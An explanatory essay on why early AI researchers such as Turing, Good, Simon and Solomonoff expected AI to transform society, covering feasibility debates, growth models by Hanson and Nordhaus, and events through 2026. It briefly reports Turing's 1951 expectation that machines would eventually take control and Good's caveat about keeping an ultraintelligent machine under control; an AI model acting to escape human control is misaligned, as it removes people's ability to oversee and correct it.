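# Why early researchers expected AI to change society, and how that drew them to a field that might have failed

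## The argument in outline: huge effects if it works, no certainty that it can

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as learning, using language and solving problems. The field got its name in the mid-1950s. For most of the decades since, its results were modest, and nobody knew whether anyone could build a machine that could think in a general way. Some researchers chose the field anyway, and some of them said they did so partly because such a machine, if built, would change society more than almost any other invention.

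Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is a recent example. In *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, a TED talk of October 2023, he gave three reasons he was drawn to AI. At five or six, he found it very strange, almost disturbing, that he was himself and was having experiences, and he later hoped that an intelligent computer might teach people something about consciousness. As a young teenager in the late 1990s, he was curious about how intelligence works, which scientists, as far as he could tell, did not know. It also seemed clear to him that AI would be "incredibly impactful" if it worked, although it was not at all obvious that progress was possible.

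These are memories from two or three decades earlier, and he has not always told the story the same way. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he also mentions the childhood puzzle, describing how he looked at his hand and wondered how it could be his. But in *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, an interview with Haikara from about 2017, he gave a simpler reason, which was that of all the things a computer could do, AI seemed "the most exciting thing by far". So it is hard to know how much the thought about impact influenced him at the time. The thought is worth examining either way, because he was far from the first to have it.

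The argument has three parts. The first is a conditional claim that if AI worked, its effects on society would be enormous. Someone can accept this without believing that AI will work. The second is a judgement of feasibility, meaning the chance of reaching the goal at all, within a career, or by a given method. Sutskever's judgement as a teenager was roughly that he couldn't tell. The third is a rule for combining the two, since large potential effects and an unknown chance of success don't settle what anyone should do. Sutskever never states a rule, but goes straight from his reasons to the conclusion that AI was "a great area to spend all my efforts on".

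The two parts of the argument need different kinds of evidence. A failed research programme is evidence about whether AI can be built, but not about how it would affect society if it were. A sceptic in 1975 could therefore have agreed that thinking machines would transform society and still have chosen another field. The claim about society could survive failed attempts to build AI, but for decades nobody could test it. Sutskever's other motives depend less on success, because an unsuccessful attempt to build an intelligent machine may still teach its builders something about intelligence, even though it will have almost no effect on society.

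A researcher already in the field can choose a method by judging which is most promising, but choosing AI over another field also depends on the absolute chance of success. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, describes a choice of method. Sutskever recalled that in 2002 and 2003, learning was something people could do and computers could not, and it was unclear whether machine learning was possible even in theory. (That overstates it, since by 1956 the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that learned.) He found nothing very promising until he met Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at his university who worked on neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that adjust their connections in response to examples. Sutskever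 liked that training such a network amounted to programming a parallel computer automatically, from data, and that the network was somewhat like a brain, which was known to work. He did not know how to make the method succeed, but he judged that it had more long-term promise than anything else available.

### Turing's version

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the same conditional argument about fifty years before Sutskever chose AI. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. The date is approximate because the archive at King's College, Cambridge, lists his typescript only as "c. 1951".

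Most of the talk is about feasibility. Turing takes up an objection based on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. According to the objection, any machine for settling mathematical statements will fail to answer in some cases where a mathematician could. He replies that such a machine is at least reliable, while mathematicians make mistakes, and he thinks those mistakes come with the ability to find entirely new methods. He therefore has in mind a machine that is sometimes wrong and sometimes produces a new and interesting statement, and whose output deserves about as much attention as a person's.

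Turing proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. A schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of its inner workings would teach it through a typewriter keyboard, with two extra keys for pleasure and pain. The machine would store past situations, its choices in them and the results, and look up similar cases whenever it had to choose again. A tape of random digits would keep its lessons from completely determining its behaviour. He thought his claim could not be stated exactly and could be proved only by how a real machine reacted to circumstances, "if indeed it can be proved at all".

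He then asks his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences. He thought intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs, but that this fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, they could sharpen their wits on one another, and at some stage people should expect them to take control. Because this part of the argument is conditional, a listener who had rejected everything about the schoolmaster could still follow it.

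The two halves of the argument are not fully independent, though. In Turing's account, machines pull ahead of people partly because they keep learning and never die, which assumes that success would produce a particular kind of machine. Anyone who predicts what AI would do if it worked has to assume something specific about what the working machine would be like.

Turing's views on feasibility have held up well. Today's leading systems learn from experience, as he expected, and they make mistakes. Their schooling is different, though, because they learn mostly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text and are then taught by feedback. They also need far more material than a human pupil. In the Stanford talk, Sutskever compared them with a student who learns calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises.

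### What "if it works" means

The first of two definitions of success that matter here is based on ability. It requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual work that people do. Sutskever describes it similarly in the TED talk, as an AI that one can teach to do anything that he, or someone else, can do.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term in this sense comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much attention to give AI. Karnofsky wanted a term that didn't specify which human abilities the machine had. An AI that only read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments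 might qualify if it sped up science enough, even if it was very bad at everything else.

Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one that an AI can meet in any of several ways. One is that it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition of this size. Another is that it can do, at roughly human cost, the work that accounted for most full-time jobs (or over half of all wages) in 2016. The last is that it is itself the main driver of the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. The jobs test only requires ability, so an AI could pass it before society had changed much.

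It is easy to assume the conclusion by accident when using these terms. "Transformative AI would have huge effects" is true by definition, so it gives nobody a reason to do anything. The early researchers had to argue for the substantive claim that AGI, or some narrower ability, would be transformative.

As for the rule, the usual candidate is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Here it is with invented numbers, counting failure as worth nothing:

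- A safe field, with a 90% chance of a result worth 10: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- AI, with a 1% chance of a result worth 10,000: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

AI has a much higher expected value than the safe field even though it fails 99 times in 100. But this result depends almost entirely on the 1% estimate. If the chance of success is really 1 in 2,000, the expected value of AI falls to 5, which is less than that of the safe field. So admitting that success was uncertain did little to settle whether AI was the better choice. Researchers needed some reason to think that the chance was closer to 1% than to 0.05%, and it is not clear that anyone in 1956 or 2003 had a good way to tell.

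Karnofsky states every part of the argument explicitly. He thought transformative AI would have an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. He put the probability of it arriving within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He followed a rule of "hits-based giving", which accepts a high risk of failure where the possible payoff is very large. But he didn't think that being unable to prove a probability is very low was a reason to treat it as reasonably high. The argument is weakest in its evidence for the 10%, which came largely from undocumented conversations, above all with three researchers who were also his friends. He accepted that outsiders might well not find this evidence convincing.

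### From Dartmouth to December 2026

The field got its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and colleagues, 1955) asked for two months and ten people. McCarthy and his colleagues called it a "conjecture" that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They were much more confident about the schedule, and thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer.

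The Dartmouth meeting did not go as planned. Its organiser, John McCarthy, wrote *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) from memory, without checking documents. He recalled that some invitees never came, most of the others stayed only briefly, and there was no real joint work. He thought the meeting did succeed in giving the subject a name that declared its long-term goal. Support was patchy even then. By McCarthy's account, IBM, where some of the earliest work took place, turned against AI in 1959 and stayed that way until about 1983.

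Funding and confidence across AI fell sharply twice, in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods known as the AI winters. Sutskever entered the field after the second had begun. In the interview with Haikara, he said that lots of people had been pursuing lots of approaches and "nothing was really working".

The revival of neural networks dates from 2012, when Sutskever, Hinton and another of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a large network that identified objects in photographs. According to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, it was far more accurate than competing approaches. Karnofsky reports that the best error rate in the annual contest on ImageNet, the collection of images that AlexNet learned from, fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, compared with about 3 in a typical year. By his figures,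 it was down to 3.6% by 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human.

The evidence available by December 2026 is very different from what researchers had in 2003. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. By then AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. Turing had treated proof-checking machines as already possible in theory, but he had to argue that a machine could contribute new and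 interesting things.

People disagree about whether this counts as AGI. In September 2026 Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view "we're there". Both were reacting to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. Earlier in the year Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims rest on weakened definitions, and that the original idea was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on fixed tests don't establish. Their point about definitions still holds, but there is now more evidence of flexible competence. On a test in which the system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7%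 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the more open question of whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends far beyond mathematics and code.

There is now much less doubt that AI can work, but people are only beginning to be able to check the claim that it would have huge effects if it did. Society has not yet gone through anything comparable to the industrial revolution.

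"Early" researchers here are those who chose AI before its success was visible, which in practice means before about 2012. Simple learning programs were already helping large companies with search and advertising by then, but nothing would have reassured someone hoping for a general thinking machine. McCarthy, who took up AI full time in 1955, and Sutskever, who knocked on Hinton's door in 2003, both count as early. A student who joined the field in 2013, after AlexNet's results had been published, was taking a much smaller risk.

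## The argument from generality: a machine that could do any intellectual work

Most inventions do one kind of job. A loom weaves and a locomotive pulls. A digital computer has no job of its own, because what it does depends on its program. Turing had worked this out in 1936, when he described a single machine that could, with suitable instructions, carry out any calculation that any other such machine could. An ordinary computer comes close to this, within the limits of its memory and speed. From there the argument runs as follows:

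1. One digital computer can run any program.
2. If a program can think, one computer can take on any intellectual task.
3. Every industry and every science depends on intellectual tasks.
4. So AI, if it worked, would affect all of them, whereas a better loom mainly affects cloth.

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the earliest AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued early on that people no longer had a monopoly on intuition, insight and learning, since "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit them also" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He admitted in the same talk that these were very strong assertions and that he could not give the detailed evidence there.

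The argument's weak point is its assumption that a program can think. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that calling this a "conjecture" let McCarthy and his Dartmouth colleagues proceed as if learning and intelligence were computable without having to support the idea. That is a fair description of 1955, when there was very little evidence either way.

Building a computer that can run any program is also different from writing a program that can do any task. A computer that plays chess and runs a payroll needs two programs, and somebody has to write both. Bender points out that people use the name AI for many unrelated technologies, including programs that play chess, translate text or predict the shapes of proteins. In the 1980s the most successful kind was the expert system, a program that applied rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. Rosenberg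 (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, lists systems from a single conference that assigned airline gates, taught geometry, handled pension funds and planned maintenance at nuclear power plants. He concluded that they had reached virtually every area. But the individual systems were not general, since each needed its own knowledge, which its builders had to extract from experts and enter.

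The philosopher Margaret Boden described the same limitation in a paper for Trappl and Vasko's *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). The expert systems of the time could not combine different fields or carry a pattern of reasoning from one to another. She still thought that AI could apply to every job that did not require personal contact, and she was unsure whether enough new jobs would replace the old ones. Thousands of narrow programs might therefore reach the whole economy eventually, but one general program would do it much faster. Large language models have made the general route look far more realistic, because the same model can draft a contract, write software and prove a theorem, though not equally well.

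### Copying what a machine has learned

Training a doctor takes many years, and training the next one takes just as long. Once a program is trained, copying it takes minutes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that teaching a machine a profession costs $10 million and setting up each copy costs $1,000. One machine would then cost $10,001,000, but 10,000 would cost $2,000 each, whereas the cost of training each person barely falls as more people are trained.

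Early researchers could already see a small version of this. In an interview with Creative Computing (1983), Simon called the program Caduceus "a pretty good diagnostician in internal medicine". Rosenberg describes a renowned internist who was convinced that only a computer program could preserve his lifetime of learning in a useful form. Rosenberg thought such programs could bring rare expertise to remote places and emergencies. He also worried that copying the programs would spread one version of the knowledge everywhere, even in fields where experts disagree, until people took it for the only version.

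Copying a machine is cheap compared with teaching it, but each copy needs hardware and electricity to run. Teaching has also become very expensive. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, report that the initial training of a single leading language model can use tens of thousands of specialised chips (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). So the economic effect of copying depends on the price of computing as well as on how much the machine can do.

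### Hanson's growth model

Around 2000, the economist Robin Hanson worked out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* how machines of this kind would affect economic growth. He started from a disagreement between economists, who had mostly seen machines raise the demand for skilled workers, and the many AI researchers who expected machines to replace those workers, much as cars replaced horses after carriages had made horses more useful.

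Hanson answered that both could happen, one after the other. Doing one job well makes other jobs more valuable, so a computer that takes over some jobs helps the people who do the rest. Within any one job, though, computers and people compete. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs, and wages rise. As they get cheaper, they take over more jobs, until few are left where people can benefit from the computers' help.

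His simplest model uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%.

In Hanson's model, labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, or L = H + U. As long as such machines cost too much, U is zero and labour grows only as fast as the human population. Once they become worth building, investors keep adding them until another machine worker earns no more than another ordinary computer. Hanson assumes that these machines can be copied cheaply, so their number can grow as fast as the demand for labour requires.

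Assuming steady growth and constant interest rates, he derives this equation:

growth of Y = (growth of A + a × growth of H + c × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − c)

Before machine workers arrive, a = α and c = γ. Afterwards, a = 0 and c = α + γ, because labour's weight moves from a slowly growing population to computers that are quickly getting cheaper. The divisor also shrinks, which reflects the reinvestment of extra output in more machines, which produce more output.

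Hanson used α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He had general technology improve by 1% a year, the population grow by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous rate of about 0.347 a year. The two cases are:

- Without machine workers: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3% a year
- With machine workers: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 0.45, or 45% a year

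The time it takes output to double falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people keep some jobs because customers want a human to serve them, so that *a* falls only to 0.05, output doubles in 27 months.

This result depends heavily on computer prices continuing to fall. If they stopped falling, the second line would become 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3% a year, which is the growth rate Hanson started with. In this model, tenfold growth requires machines both to replace people and to keep getting cheaper.

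Hanson considered his estimate conservative, mainly because technology in the basic model improves no faster when the economy grows faster. When he let technology improve with production experience, shifting even a small part of labour's weight to machines made growth accelerate without end. Other simplifications push his estimate up. New capital in the model is ready immediately and never wears out, but construction delays that hardly matter at 4% growth would matter a lot in an economy that doubled every 18 months.

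In the model, human wages rise with output per person until machine workers arrive, then fall along with computer prices, possibly to less than people need to live on. Average human income could still rise rapidly if people kept a constant share of the capital. The model supports the claim that society would change enormously, but not the claim that most people would be better off, which depends on who owns the machines.

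Hanson also cited his own projection from historical growth trends, which had a median date of about 2025 for a shift to an economy that doubles every one to two years, though he stressed the large uncertainty. No such shift had happened by late 2026, which counts against the projection. Its absence is only a weak test of the equation, because machines were not yet doing most jobs.

### The last tenth of the work

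In Hanson's formula, a large amount of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. The result is very different if tasks cannot replace one another at all.

Suppose that making a product takes 100 hours of work, and that AI can do 90 of those hours' work instantly and for free. A person still has to do the other 10. If all the workers can move to the remaining tasks, output rises tenfold, but no further, however good the AI becomes at its 90%. If some workers can't do those tasks, output rises by less.

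If machines take over a share s of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − s). That factor is 2 when s is 50%, 10 when it is 90%, and 100 when it is 99%. Under this formula, there is no limit once machines can do all the work. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last small share of the work, which is why the word "any" in "any intellectual work" matters so much.

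In a formula of Hanson's type, the tasks' exponents add up to one. If machines do a thousand times as much work on 90% of the tasks, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500. The two formulas' results differ by a factor of about 50, even though AI has taken over the same share of the work in both.

A permanent bottleneck rules out growth that keeps accelerating, but it still leaves room for enormous change. If output rose tenfold over thirty years, it would grow by about 8% a year, several times the usual rate in rich countries.

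### Nordhaus's search for an acceleration

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), also centers on how easily one thing can replace another. Nordhaus defined the "Singularity" as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, and he looked for signs of it in US data.

His argument uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Nordhaus illustrates the limits of substitution by noting that consumers may love their iPhones but cannot eat what the phones produce. If the elasticity between information and everything else is above one, information takes a growing share of spending or production, and its rapid progress raises growth across the economy. If it is below one, people spend a shrinking share on information as it gets cheaper, and growth eventually depends on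 whatever improves slowly.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant supply of labour, an elasticity of 1.25, and technology that made capital 10% more productive each year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then rose very steeply after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital. Because an acceleration could be coming without being obvious in headline growth, he looked for other signs with seven tests, one on consumer spending and six on production.

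| What an approaching acceleration would involve | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending moves towards goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight movement away from them | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | A rise of about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 2100 before growth passes 20% |
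| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | A fall of 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output | Negative |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | A rise in software from 0.7% of capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
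| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth of 2.3% a year in 1960–1990, 2.6% in 1990–2000 and 1.5% in 2000–2013 in private business | Negative |

One objection is that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute, especially free services. Nordhaus estimated the value of the time people spent online for personal purposes and found that including it would have raised annual productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points, far too little to hide an acceleration.

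These tests are good evidence that computing was not yet speeding up the whole economy by 2015. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940, yet productivity growth had not accelerated. They are much weaker evidence about a machine that can do any intellectual work, because his dates come from extending past trends, and those trends reflect computers that could replace people in only some tasks. A general machine would change the elasticity, because computing could then supply the labour that had been scarce. Nordhaus himself writes that productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could duplicate humans.

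### Simon's dissent

Nordhaus made that remark in answer to Simon, who accepted the argument from generality but not the usual economic conclusion. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which Nordhaus quotes, Simon expected that "in our time" computers would be able to do anything a person can do, a prediction that was much too early. Yet he thought automation would bring only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Gray (1970), who reviewed the book for a Michigan student newspaper, reported that Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative, a combination Gray found remarkable.

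Simon had a theoretical argument about who would gain. In a competitive market, the price of a good, set here at 1, equals the cost of the labour and capital that go into it:

1 = w · a_L + (1 + r) · a_K

Here w is the wage, r is the interest rate, and a_L and a_K are the amounts of labour and capital in each unit. A better technology reduces those amounts, so at the old wage and interest rate the good would cost less than 1 to make. Competition then bids up wages, interest rates or both until the cost is back to 1. Simon expected almost all the gain to go to workers, because he thought the supply of capital could expand easily and keep interest rates steady. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces a modern result back to this book: new technology should raise average wages if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods.

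Hanson reached the opposite conclusion about wages, also with steady interest rates. One reason is that only workers and investors can receive the gains in Simon's equation, while Hanson's model assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, which allows wages to fall. The theory alone does not settle whether workers would gain.

Simon also thought about how people and machines would divide the work. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds a principle of comparative advantage in Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. Under this principle, people should specialise in whatever they do relatively well, even if a machine is better at everything, because a machine working on one task can't spend that time on another. This is a good reason to expect that people would still have something to do, but a weaker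 reason to expect good wages, because cheap copying makes machine time less and less scarce.

Some of Simon's contemporaries thought that even ordinary economic growth would be too much. Simon projected average US incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, in 1960s dollars, or growth of about 3.5% a year. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts that the economist Robert Heilbroner extended the series a century ahead, to $224,000, and argued that demand would hit a ceiling long before that. Simon (1966) replied in a letter to the New York Review of Books that the world's economic problems in his generation and the next would be ones of scarcity, "not of intolerable abundance".

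Simon was right about scarcity, but growth was slower than he expected. According to Nordhaus, real pay across the US economy rose by 1.8% a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% from 2000 to 2013. Simon forecast family income rather than pay, but the shortfall is large. These figures don't test his more surprising prediction, because computers in those decades were far from able to do everything a person could.

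Nordhaus's criticism seems right to me for a fully general machine. Simon assumed that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant, and that assumption would no longer hold if machines could replace all labour.

 His forecast could still hold if capable machines stayed expensive, or if enough of the work remained out of their reach.

### The economy in late 2026

In 2026 the US economy had very capable machines and fairly ordinary growth, which looks a lot like Simon's forecast, although the most quoted figures measure something else.

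Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated how much building data centres had raised US output. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. This exceeded the earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and Furman put that extra spending into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. GDP came out only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom, because he assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which do not add to US output. The effect rose to about 0.6% when he included the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend.

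This estimate measures how building AI affects demand. It leaves out anything AI produces once it is running, so equally expensive but useless buildings would have had much the same effect in this calculation. It is therefore almost no evidence for or against the argument from generality. Furman did see signs of higher productivity, but called them "debatable and not large".

 

Productivity is the better test. Carollo and colleagues found that AI adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged that AI had so far had a small effect on total US productivity, and attributed the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the autumn's advances, and still thought large and lasting effects on productivity were likely.

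CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points to a similar gap. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% over the four quarters to early 2026, while total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and equipment do not explain, grew by just 0.07%, adjusted for how intensively firms used their labour and equipment. One year of this measure is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that AI had already sped up the economy.

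Two of the conditions in the economic models seem to be moving in the expected direction. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, by Furman's figures, while spending on data centres surged. That shift should raise information's share of capital, one of the two signs that Nordhaus had already found. Although memory chips became more expensive, Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, much faster than the halving every two years that Hanson assumed. Another condition, the replacement of human labour across most jobs, has not yet been met.

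Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, suggest a reason for the delay. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to know whether trials could become faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers. Such reform would shrink the last tenth of the work in the bottleneck example.

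Their argument concerns how quickly a capable machine would change society, so it counts against a sudden transformation but not a large one. They also question whether the machines are general enough yet. In their tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The Riemann proof was a different kind of task, because a computer could check every step.

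Hanson's model would also lead us to expect slow growth in 2026, since computers contribute little to growth while they do only a small share of jobs. In one of his examples, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, while output per person grows by 22% a year. If that is even roughly right, ordinary growth beforehand would give little warning of the change.

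## The argument from self-improvement: machines that design better machines

In Hanson's basic model, machines take over people's jobs, but technology keeps improving by 1% a year no matter how many machines there are. Decades earlier, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, argued that the rate of improvement would change. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that could do any intellectual work could also design its successor.

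### Good's argument

In 1962 Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned from evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of it, and only about a million of those years involved anything human. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. By latent intelligence he seems to have meant a capacity to learn, since the lizard was "totally unable to play draughts". After that he expected the steps to get easier:

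1. A lizard's handicap is its small brain, so a larger machine of the same kind, at many times the expense, could probably match a baby.
2. A further small percentage increase in cost would produce a baby Newton, or better.
3. People would educate this machine, teach it how they had built it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good wrote that at this stage there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, by which he meant that science would advance far faster than it ever had.

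Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if they could keep it under control.

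Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People can build a machine that designs machines better than the best human designers do.
2. The machines it designs will be better designers than it is.
3. The gains will not shrink so quickly from one generation to the next that the process peters out.
4. Nothing outside the design work, such as building factories or waiting for experiments, will hold the process up for long.

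The first premise is about feasibility, and the second is plausible once the first is true. The argument depends most on the third. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% better, ability grows more than a hundredfold after 50 generations. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, even though every machine still designs a better one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the optimistic version of this premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Neither of Good's papers gives much reason to believe the thesis.

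Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In a note to the 1962 essay, he suggested that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as some companies and countries are too large to run well. He also suggested that people are not cleverer because a bigger head would make them top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

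His date was badly wrong, but he got some of the details right. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems are neural networks. The language models of about 2023 also fit a description in his 1962 essay fairly well. He thought that if there were a ceiling on machine intelligence, people might have to settle for machines with an immense memory and modest intelligence, which would translate languages and write poetry at great speed, mostly without inspiration.

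The order of events was different, though. By late November 2026, AI had already solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In a podcast from that time, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that in 2027 AI would control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Good may have been right that the abilities people share with lizards are the hard part, but AI solved these mathematical problems without mastering those abilities first.

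### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had attended the Dartmouth meeting, put a version of the argument into equations. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out seven milestones, the first of which had already happened.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's timing | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the Dartmouth meeting | 1956 | Reached |
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 | No agreed theory |
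| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | Partly reached, with people still directing the work |
| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and absorb it | 5 to 10 years after B | Reached |
| E: problem-solving near human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D | Reached in mathematics, uneven elsewhere |
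| F: the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | Not reached |
| G: many times that capacity | About 11 more years | Not reached |

Solomonoff considered Milestone B the critical bottleneck, and complained that the commercial success of expert systems was luring bright graduate students away from general theory. In the end researchers got to D, and to much of E, without B. Even the people who build today's models find their abilities hard to foresee, as the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. (Solomonoff's own speciality was prediction from data, which is how these models learn, so he was closer to the eventual method than his list suggests.)

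His model covers what happens after Milestone E, when machines can do computer science. It has three quantities:

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It starts at 1.
- x is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole original community.

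Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows each year by what the money buys. The left side of the second is the percentage growth rate of x, which Solomonoff made proportional to the number of researchers. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years with the original community, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. If the community doubles, the doubling time falls to two years.

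To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide the first by it:

dc/dx = R/(Ac), so c dc = (R/A) dx

Integrating both sides from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives:

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1)

Rearranged, this is Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Since Rx is also the rate at which the community grows:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The important part is c². In exponential growth, a community twice as large adds members twice as fast. Here, once c is large, it adds them four times as fast, because there are more researchers and each dollar buys more machines. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, which means that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The time it takes, T, comes from adding up the time spent at each size:

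T = ∫ dc / (A(c² − 1)/2 + R), from c = 1 to infinity

If R is greater than A/2, set q = √(2R/A − 1). Then T = 2 arctan(q)/(Aq).

If R is less than A/2, set m = √(1 − 2R/A). Then T = ln((1 + m)/(1 − m))/(Am).

| R | Solomonoff's T, in years | T from the formulas, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
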